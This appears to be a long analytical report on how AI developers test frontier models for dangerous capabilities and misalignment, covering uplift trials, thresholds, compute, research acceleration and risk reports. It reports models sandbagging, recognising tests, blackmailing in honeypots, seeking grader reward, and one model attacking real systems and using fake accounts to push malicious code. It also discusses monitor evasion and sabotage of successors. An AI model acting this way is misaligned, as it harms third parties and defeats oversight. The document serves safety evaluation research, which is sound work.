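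More attempts would solve that problem, but they don't help if the testers have set the model up badly. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in March 2026, is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test software and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. Testers who used only the standard software would have underestimated the model by about 30 points and ranked it below Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 79% with that software.

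A model may also fail a test on purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that models are increasingly able to tell tests from real use, and warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. Anthropic gives models' growing ability to "detect and manipulate testing" as one reason it can't guarantee it will always meet its own recommendations on misaligned systems. To check for deliberate failure, testers can train the model on correct answers and see whether its score jumps, but they may not have correct answers for the most dangerous tasks.

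Even an accurate test result goes out of date, because a model can become more capable after the test. Developers now get much of their improvement after a model's initial training, for example by letting it use more computing power to work through a problem before it answers. People also connect models to new software that earlier tests did not cover.

Finally, a test can become too easy. A benchmark is "saturated" when most new models, including harmless ones, score near the top. A high score then no longer indicates danger, and the developer can no longer use the test as evidence of safety. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update for METR, reports that the abilities needed for AI research have become harder to measure. METR has added much longer tasks to its tests, but it had to estimate how long people would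 need to complete them.

Open Philanthropy warned in a call for research proposals that if-then commitments depend on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations were not on track to play that role.

### A trial with 153 novices

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes uplift trials much like the one Heron's testers ran, in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps towards making a biological weapon. The Forum helped pay for the largest public trial of this kind.

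*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. Nobody taught them or gave them a protocol, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

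The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group did so, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

This does not prove that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. There were also signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without it, and they did so about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of them.

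Heron's maker set its warning level at a gap of 10 percentage points between the two groups. In the simple comparison, the top of the 95% range is a 2.6-fold increase in the success rate, from 6.6% to about 17%, which puts the gap just above the warning level. Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined evidence from all five tasks. For the three central tasks, its best estimate was a 1.3-fold increase and the top of its range was 2.35-fold. An increase of 2.35-fold would take the success rate to about 15.5%, which puts the gap just below the warning level. The maker could therefore clear Heron or restrict it depending on which analysis it preferred. It should choose the analysis before it sees the data, whereas Hong and colleagues added the combined analysis afterwards.

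The trial also does not show what better users or better models could do. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, a weakness that newer biology software has reduced. But participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, so even the few who succeeded were a long way from making a weapon. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. When they published, six months after the last session, the models they had tested were no longer the best available.

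### Acting when nobody can rule the danger out

Claude Opus 4 was among the models the participants could use. Anthropic had applied its ASL-3 safeguards to it a month before the trial began, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. The trial doesn't show whether it had, and Anthropic had to decide nine months before the results came out. A missing filter might help someone start an epidemic, a far greater harm than the inconvenience an unnecessary one would cause some legitimate biologists.

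OpenAI made a similar decision about Astra in August 2026, when it had only "preliminary evidence" that the model might reach OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused some work, and less than four weeks later it confirmed that the model had reached that level, so the precaution was clearly right in this case. The doubt was easier to resolve than it would have been in biology. Testers can let a model attack software in a closed network and see whether it gets in, but they can't ethically run the last stage of a biological attack.

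In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biology threshold, which concerns new weapons. It was already treating an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold. In "Fable and Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that tests for dangerous capabilities would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

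His doubt seems justified, because nobody could repeat Hong's trial for this threshold. Anthropic would need many well-funded teams. Half would work with the model, and each of the others would work with one of the few hundred specialists it might replace. The threshold also specifies weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The evidence has to come instead from smaller tasks and from the opinions of experts, who have never seen a model do the whole job and may not recognise the first one that can.

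Being unable to rule out a dangerous capability is a good reason for caution, but the result depends on the developer's tests and standards as well as the model. A developer could never rule anything out with poor tests, but if its standards were low, it could do so after a few failed attempts to elicit the capability. Companies should therefore say how much doubt they will tolerate. Heron's maker might promise to apply its safeguards unless it is 95% sure that the gap between the two groups is below 10 points. A small trial would leave more doubt, which would count against the company and give it a reason to pay for a larger one.

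### Can safety buffers keep up?

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest how fast a model could cross a safety buffer. The leading models scored under 1% in March 2026, and by November one had scored 100%, an average rise of about 12 percentage points a month.

If a dangerous ability improved at the same rate on a similar test, a model's score would rise from a warning level of 20% to a danger level of 60% in a little over three months. Testing every three months, as Anthropic first promised, would only just be enough. With the six-month interval it adopted in 2024, the company might see a score below the warning level in one test and above the danger level in the next. Scores also tend to jump when a new model arrives, so a single generation could cross the whole gap between the two levels.

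ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure anything dangerous, and percentages can exaggerate the speed of progress. Psychologists who design exams often use item response theory, which in a simple form gives the chance of solving a task as:

**P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(ability − difficulty)</sup>)**

A model's chance of passing a task is 5% when its ability is three units below the task's difficulty and 95% when it is three units above. If all the tasks in a benchmark are about equally hard, a model needs to gain only six units to go from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything. On a benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty, the same gain would raise the score more gradually. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this theory to put many benchmarks on one scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index can then score a model that has taken only some of the tests.

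Task length is another scale that can measure abilities well beyond those of current models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's original data, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. At that pace it grows 2.8-fold in six months, so a sixfold buffer with tests every six months would be enough. If it doubled every two months, it would grow eightfold between tests and exceed the buffer.

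Buffers can probably keep up for abilities that software can test automatically, if companies test more often as progress speeds up. Trials with people are too slow to repeat that often. A developer could apply its safeguards as soon as an automated test shows a warning sign, then remove them if a later trial shows that the model is harmless.

### Computing power as a substitute for tests

Lawmakers like to base thresholds on training compute, as California did when it set SB 53's at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, because a company can estimate compute before training begins. A model's poor performance on tests can't conceal how much compute was used to train it, either.

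Many capable models now fall below that line. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the growth in ability in recent years to better algorithms. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that were among the most capable of their time. A forum post, backslashN's Shortform (2026), notes that this count includes the later stages of training and calls it bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring computing power. A reply adds that the most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, may still be above the line.

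Compute becomes a worse proxy each year because developers need less of it for the same result. Ho and colleagues estimated in "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in about fifteen months, and even the lower threshold that Anthropic now recommends would no longer cover it.

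But estimates of the rate vary widely. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains made training about 44 times as efficient in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. Their experiments used at most 10<sup>19</sup> operations and covered only the first stage of training, so they may have missed much of what the large companies have learned. At their rate, the tenfold drop would take more than three and a half years.

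Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that relying on the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Low training compute isn't evidence that a model is safe, but compute is still useful for deciding which developers must run tests, since Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

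Pretraining loss, the measure of text prediction that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed for shared limits, reflects improvements in data and algorithms but not the gains from later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A company could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to any text containing one, so its loss is infinite and it appears useless. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

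### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has two alternative conditions. A model meets the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is about speed, and has two parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate. "Normal" means both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research.
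- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or more computing power, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year because compute and the efficiency of algorithms each triple. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years' growth into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

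Now suppose computing power still only triples. Algorithms then have to become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient in a year, which is three normal years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3). Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own time. If labour and computing power matter equally, the pace of discovery depends on the square root of their product, so tripling the pace with the same computers takes nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first, and stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

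So employees can feel far more productive while overall progress speeds up only a little. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up progress by only 15% to 20%. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

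Asking staff has not worked well either. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low, based partly on a survey of its employees. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

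METR then tried to measure the speed of progress itself in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unpublished data and interviews with staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The assessment mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and its baseline was progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

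| Estimate | Progress compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with every developer's models included | 1.4 times |

The threshold is a speed-up by a factor of 2, and analyses differed on whether Anthropic had crossed it. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less certain in the private version of the same document, where it called a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that document. In its review of the document, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models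 might already have crossed the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had crossed it. Anthropic wrote in a share filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and by 10 November it wrote that it had done so.

The cause of the speed-up is even harder to establish than its size. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for example because reinforcement learning worked so well. Anthropic's rule avoids part of this problem because it requires only that automation plausibly played a large role. Outsiders can't properly judge even whether this is plausible, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible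 interpretations.

The index also measures the wrong thing for the first condition, because it covers well-specified tasks, while a research team has to decide which questions are worth asking. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. This is some evidence that models could not yet replace a whole research team in November 2026. The result has the same weaknesses as any other failed test, although the task was close to the real job and experts judged the results.

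### Evidence that would settle it

A larger trial would do much to answer this question for novices and known pathogens. If about 6.6% of people succeed without AI, researchers need roughly 400 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, about five times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Researchers should train the participants to use the models well, give them the best available tools, and repeat the trial as models improve. The result should count as reassuring only if the top of the estimated range is below a limit that the developer published beforehand.

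To test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, outside teams could keep improving its tools and giving it more time, and record how its success rate changes. If the rate levels off far below the danger level despite much more effort, that is better evidence that the capability is absent than a single low score. If the rate is still rising when the money runs out, the testers haven't found the model's limit.

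The most informative experiment on how much AI contributes to AI research would be to take AI away from some randomly chosen teams for a few months and compare their progress with that of the other teams. This would separate the effect of AI from that of new staff and bigger computers. It would also slow the developer's work, so a developer is unlikely to volunteer while its rivals don't slow down. A less disruptive step would be to fix the index, the baseline and the method of analysis before the next measurement, and let an outside reviewer publish the result.

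All of these methods rely on the model performing as well as it can. If a model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed, the outside team's curve would level off and the novices would get poor advice, just as if the ability were missing.

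## What would count as evidence that a system is aligned?

A model may fail a test on purpose if it is inclined to, so testers can't be sure what it can do unless they also know something about its inclinations. Developers of the most capable models need to know about these inclinations anyway, because the safety case for a model that could cause serious harm depends partly on the model being trustworthy.

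Anthropic's August 2026 risk report defines misalignment as a property of the computation inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it can influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act. By this definition, which Mowshowitz quotes and mostly likes, a model can be misaligned even if everything it writes looks harmless. Anthropic adds that a full understanding might take tools that don't exist yet, so for now all the evidence is indirect.

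### What three million clean tests would show

The most direct approach is to give a model a chance to misbehave and see whether it does. Testers often use honeypots, invented situations in which misbehaving would help the model reach its goal. In a well-known one, a model learns from a company's emails that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues) reports four more kinds of failure in leading models: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers.

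Such tests are good at proving that a fault exists, but a run of clean results proves much less. If a model fails each trial with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n**

Testers need about three million trials without a failure to get the bound down to one in a million, or about 4.7 million trials if one fails. Even one in a million may not be low enough, because a company whose copies of Heron carry out ten million tasks a year could expect up to ten failures a year.

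The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that testers notice every failure. The table shows how strong the evidence from three million trials with no observed failures would be if one of these assumptions were wrong.

| What goes wrong | What the trials are worth |
|---|---|
| Testers run 3,000 scenarios 1,000 times each, and a model always acts the same way in the same scenario | 3,000 trials, for a bound of 1 in 1,000 |
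| Graders notice only one failure in ten | 300,000 trials, for a bound of 1 in 100,000 |
| The model recognises 99% of the tests and always behaves well in those | 30,000 trials, for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
| The tests are samples of ordinary work, and only one task in ten million offers a chance to do serious harm | Most likely no relevant trials at all, so no bound |

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens the evidence from testing more than this arithmetic suggests. The 99% figure is an assumption, because nobody knows the true one, and if the model recognises every test, more testing adds nothing. In the last row, there is a 74% chance that the three million tasks include no dangerous opportunity. Testers can invent such opportunities, but an unguarded chance to rewrite a successor's training data looks a lot like a test. They have to choose between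 realistic situations with little at stake and high-stakes ones that the model may recognise as tests.

Rohan Subramani's *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (2026) gives about a 90% chance that today's AI systems do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If they do, he thinks there is an 80% chance that this will stay true up to early superintelligence. He still thinks misalignment could carry more than a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, because of what the systems do on the remaining inputs. If he is right, a model's average behaviour is nearly irrelevant to the worst outcomes. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the risk comes from systems that consistently have large unintended goals, though he wasn't confident.

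### When a model believes that nothing is real

Evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the real situation more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked.

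The stated belief therefore can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic called the actions misaligned but narrow, because the models only tried to solve the exercise. This is weak evidence against hidden aims, but it also shows that a model can do real damage without them.

Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar problem in tests where it had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. With so few runs, the true rate could be between about 11% and 35%, but the result shows that something is wrong even without a precise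 rate.

Newer models behaved better, and Anthropic and the Institute disagree about why. The improvement is good news if it came from better training. But if the newer models were quicker to recognise a test, they may be no safer than Mythos 5, and testers will find it harder to tell how safe they are.

Records of what models have already done avoid some of these problems, because nobody had to invent the situations. But a search can miss incidents in records it doesn't cover. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in another set of transcripts, also from models with internet access, that it had overlooked. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing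 else as severe.

Putting 481 million into the formula would not show that the failure rate is below 1 in 160 million, because the search looked for one kind of incident, Claude may have missed some, and many of the transcripts came from training and tests. Records of customers' use are closer to what a developer wants to know about, but they cover only the opportunities to fail that people have given the model so far.

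### Auditors and instruments

In an alignment audit, people or other AI models question a model, put it in many different situations and follow up anything odd. Audits can find faults that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic first ran an audit during training with its Claude 4 models and found several faults, including a willingness to blackmail. Automated auditors can examine far more situations than people can, but a model auditing a close relative may have the same blind spots. Even so, when Anthropic asked Claude to review the August risk report, Claude raised the fair criticism that Anthropic might be training its models towards the company's own measures of alignment.

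Auditors also read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal a fault. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a partly trained OpenAI model. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt suggested that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should please the grader, and answered 4. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down, and that its written reasoning often doesn't match what it then does. Training can make the reasoning even less reliable if developers reward it for looking good. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic disclosed having exposed its models' reasoning to a fair amount of this pressure.

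Interpretability research tries to avoid this problem by examining a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. Researchers can train a detector on these numbers to identify when the model is using a certain idea, whether or not the model mentions it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that such a detector found awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this could affect what it did.

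No behavioural test could provide that evidence. But the 5% includes only what the detector found, so the true share could be higher. Researchers can also look only for ideas they know how to recognise, so every detector would miss a harmful aim that the model represents in an unfamiliar way.

### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

In reinforcement learning, a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend behaves the same as one whose goal is a high score from the grader, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark and colleagues found a way to tell the two apart, using a choice with no moral content.

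Programmers can write many loops in the Python language in two ways, as a "for-loop" or as a "list comprehension". The researchers took two copies of the same model and gave each some extra training on invented articles, papers and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops. For the other, they implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated:

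**grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers for-loops**

If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second used them 30% of the time, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. Reversing the preferences matters because any model might use more comprehensions after reading a lot about them.

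The team applied this to several stages of one training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the leadership, the gap stayed near zero. So the model had become more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

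Honesty followed the same pattern. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. At the early stage, the model's honesty depended little on what it believed graders rewarded, but at the late stage it depended heavily on this.

The method also passed a reasonable check. Redwood Research, a safety group, had separately trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit flaws in its grading. The gap was 86 points for that model and 33 for the unmodified version. The gap changed much less for a second model that had learned the habit less thoroughly.

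These results don't show that the released version of o3 was a reward-seeker, since safety training came later. But they make good scores on alignment tests weaker evidence of alignment. A model that seeks approval will do well on such a test if it thinks the testers reward honesty, so a good score doesn't distinguish it from an honest model. More safety training might not help, because it could just teach the model what graders want.

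### Which training carries over

A developer can test a model in only a tiny fraction of the situations it will meet, so it needs some reason to expect good behaviour in the rest. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training whose effects would carry over to untested situations. They gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

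| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples, in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the examples with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

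The last row is surprising because in those conversations the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, whereas in the honeypots the AI has to act. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

Training on situations like the test improved the test score but not the results on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky because the developer loses a way of detecting misalignment while most of the misalignment remains. For example, after training on imitation honeypots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. The model trained on ethical advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on the broader audit.

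The team also trained a model on texts about the constitution and on stories of AI characters behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In similar experiments, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

This is some of the best evidence for optimism about alignment, because it suggests that a model can learn something like a character and apply it where nobody trained it to. A less encouraging explanation is that practice with ethical dilemmas makes a model better at spotting an ethics test. The broader audit is only partial evidence against this, since it is also a test. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, and say they can't rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful action on its own. They also don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat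 if its training rewarded cheating.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values. A developer who looked only at the alignment training, or at behaviour in the situations it covered, might not be able to tell which values it had produced.

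### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

Anthropic has made the most detailed public attempt to turn such evidence into a conclusion. It rated the risk from its models' misalignment as "very low" in its October 2025 pilot and again in February 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the latest report, notes that the rating has since risen to "low". The August report covers the models Anthropic had by 15 July, including Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

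Anthropic considers eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe, such as by holding back effort on safety research, poisoning a successor's training data or escaping from the company's servers. For each kind of misalignment, it multiplies the probability that it exists by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. The table gives the main claims and objections to them, mostly from Mowshowitz, who accepts several of the claims for today's models but finds some of the arguments for them weak.

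| Anthropic's claim | Main support | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence | In tests they are bad at hidden reasoning and at disguising what they do | A model that had these abilities might conceal them in tests |
| Known misalignment will do little catastrophic harm | The misbehaviour seen so far served the task the model was working on | Harm that is a side effect of a task can also be serious |
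| Severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely | It would have shown up in training, audits or use | Audits are least reliable when a model is dangerous and knows about them |
| Severe misalignment in particular situations will do little harm, though Anthropic is less sure of this | Experience with earlier models, and the number of steps a model would have to get right | The particular situation might be one in which nobody is watching |
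| Anthropic would probably stop most attempts | A model would have to try several times, and monitors would catch it at least once | Anthropic noticed the break-ins during its hacking tests only when OpenAI's troubles prompted a review |

Anthropic treats the lack of evidence for hidden misalignment as evidence that there isn't any, which is fair only if its models can't hide it well. Anthropic claims that they lack the covert capabilities to do so, and acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

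A calculation with invented numbers shows why that is a problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Heron has a dangerous aim in some situations, a 5% chance that it would then make a competent attempt at sabotage, and a 20% chance that the attempt would get past the monitors. The overall risk is 0.1%. Now suppose Heron is much better at concealment than its maker thinks. The clean audits are weaker evidence, so the first figure rises to 20%. The chance of a competent attempt rises to 25%, and the chance that it gets past the monitors rises to 80%. The overall risk is now 4%, forty times the original estimate, because a single mistake made all three figures too low.

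Anthropic allowed for this kind of doubt. It thought its claims implied a very low risk from the routes it considered, but it rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain. When it published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's behaviour in the AI Security Institute's tests.

### METR's review

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove passages, but did neither.

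The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had included in the internal version but withheld from the public one led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

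Anthropic and METR agree on the rating but would expect it to hold for different lengths of time. If the risk is low because of alignment training, the next model may well be safe too, but if it is low because the current models are weak, the rating will no longer hold when a stronger model arrives. The two positions are closer than they look, because Anthropic also relies on the models' weakness when it cites their lack of covert capabilities.

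That limit may not hold for long. By November, METR thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's warning threshold for automated research. A model that does much of a laboratory's work has more chances to interfere with that work and probably understands the monitoring better, although being good at research doesn't necessarily make it good at concealment.

### What would be enough for a stronger model?

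A developer could start by measuring how good its auditors are. It could train hidden aims into some copies of a model and test whether the auditors can find them without being told which copies have them. Suppose Heron's maker thinks there is a 10% chance that Heron has a dangerous hidden aim. If its auditors find 80% of planted aims and raise no false alarms, a clean audit lowers that chance to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.90), or about 2%. But aims that weren't planted may be harder to find. If the auditors catch only 20% of those, the chance falls only to about 8%.

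Lowering the estimated probability of a hidden aim from 10% to 1 in 10,000 would take auditors who miss fewer than one hidden aim in a thousand. By the 3/n rule, the maker would have to plant more than 3,000 aims, and its auditors would have to find every one. Even then, aims that arise by accident might not resemble planted ones. Audits alone probably can't support a very low probability.

The developer could add kinds of evidence that would fail for different reasons. It could measure the grader gap throughout training, for honesty as well as coding style, and show that it stays near zero. Outsiders could write tests that the training team never sees, and the team could predict the results. Interpretability researchers could show that their tools reveal a planted aim even when the model denies having one. Red-teamers could measure how often the monitors miss sabotage during real internal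 work. If all of these came out well for several generations of models, a claim of trustworthiness would deserve much more confidence than it does now. No developer has published such a set of results for a leading model.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing how to verify safety claims before methods exist that could support those claims. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game the benchmarks. She finds it hard to bound the risk confidently, even for the next few months.

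Optimists can reply that this demands too much. The failures of 2026 were mostly clumsy and left long written records, which one would not expect from skilled deceivers. Teaching a model why some actions are wrong also worked better than many people expected. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025), an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought that most models of late 2025 were already "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose the values that Claude 3 Opus would reach on reflection over those of an average person, though he thought it a close call. But he remained very worried about future systems, and skilled deception would also be missing from the record if it had occurred and gone unnoticed.

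Optimists might also point out that companies hire people without proof of good character, relying instead on checking references, limiting a newcomer's access and extending it as trust grows. A developer can do the same with a model, and the early stages would produce useful evidence. But a dishonest employee's colleagues usually don't share his aims and may report him, whereas the copies of Heron that check other copies' work would probably share any hidden aim those copies had.

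## Should the decision come before training, internal use or release?

A company that extends trust to a model in stages has to decide which stage needs the first serious check. Most early frameworks put that check just before public release. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for instance, required safeguards during development only for models at its Critical level. This made sense when developers worried mainly about misuse by customers, since few people can misuse a model that only the company can reach. Several developers have since added earlier checks.

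### Harm before the first customer

A model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, because both now involve letting it run code and use software tools. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI says it keeps strict controls at this stage because the model has not finished its safety training and takes huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually. Another reason is that researchers sometimes run models on a larger scale than the public can. They once set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematics problem.

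A thief can copy a model's weights as soon as they exist. If a company checks its security only just before release, it may have left a dangerous model poorly protected for months.

The model may also help to build its successor. Suppose a company finishes training a model called Heron in January, starts using it for internal research in February, and plans to release it in July. By June, Heron has helped the company's staff train Heron 2. If Heron is misaligned, it could already have sabotaged Heron 2 before the release check begins.

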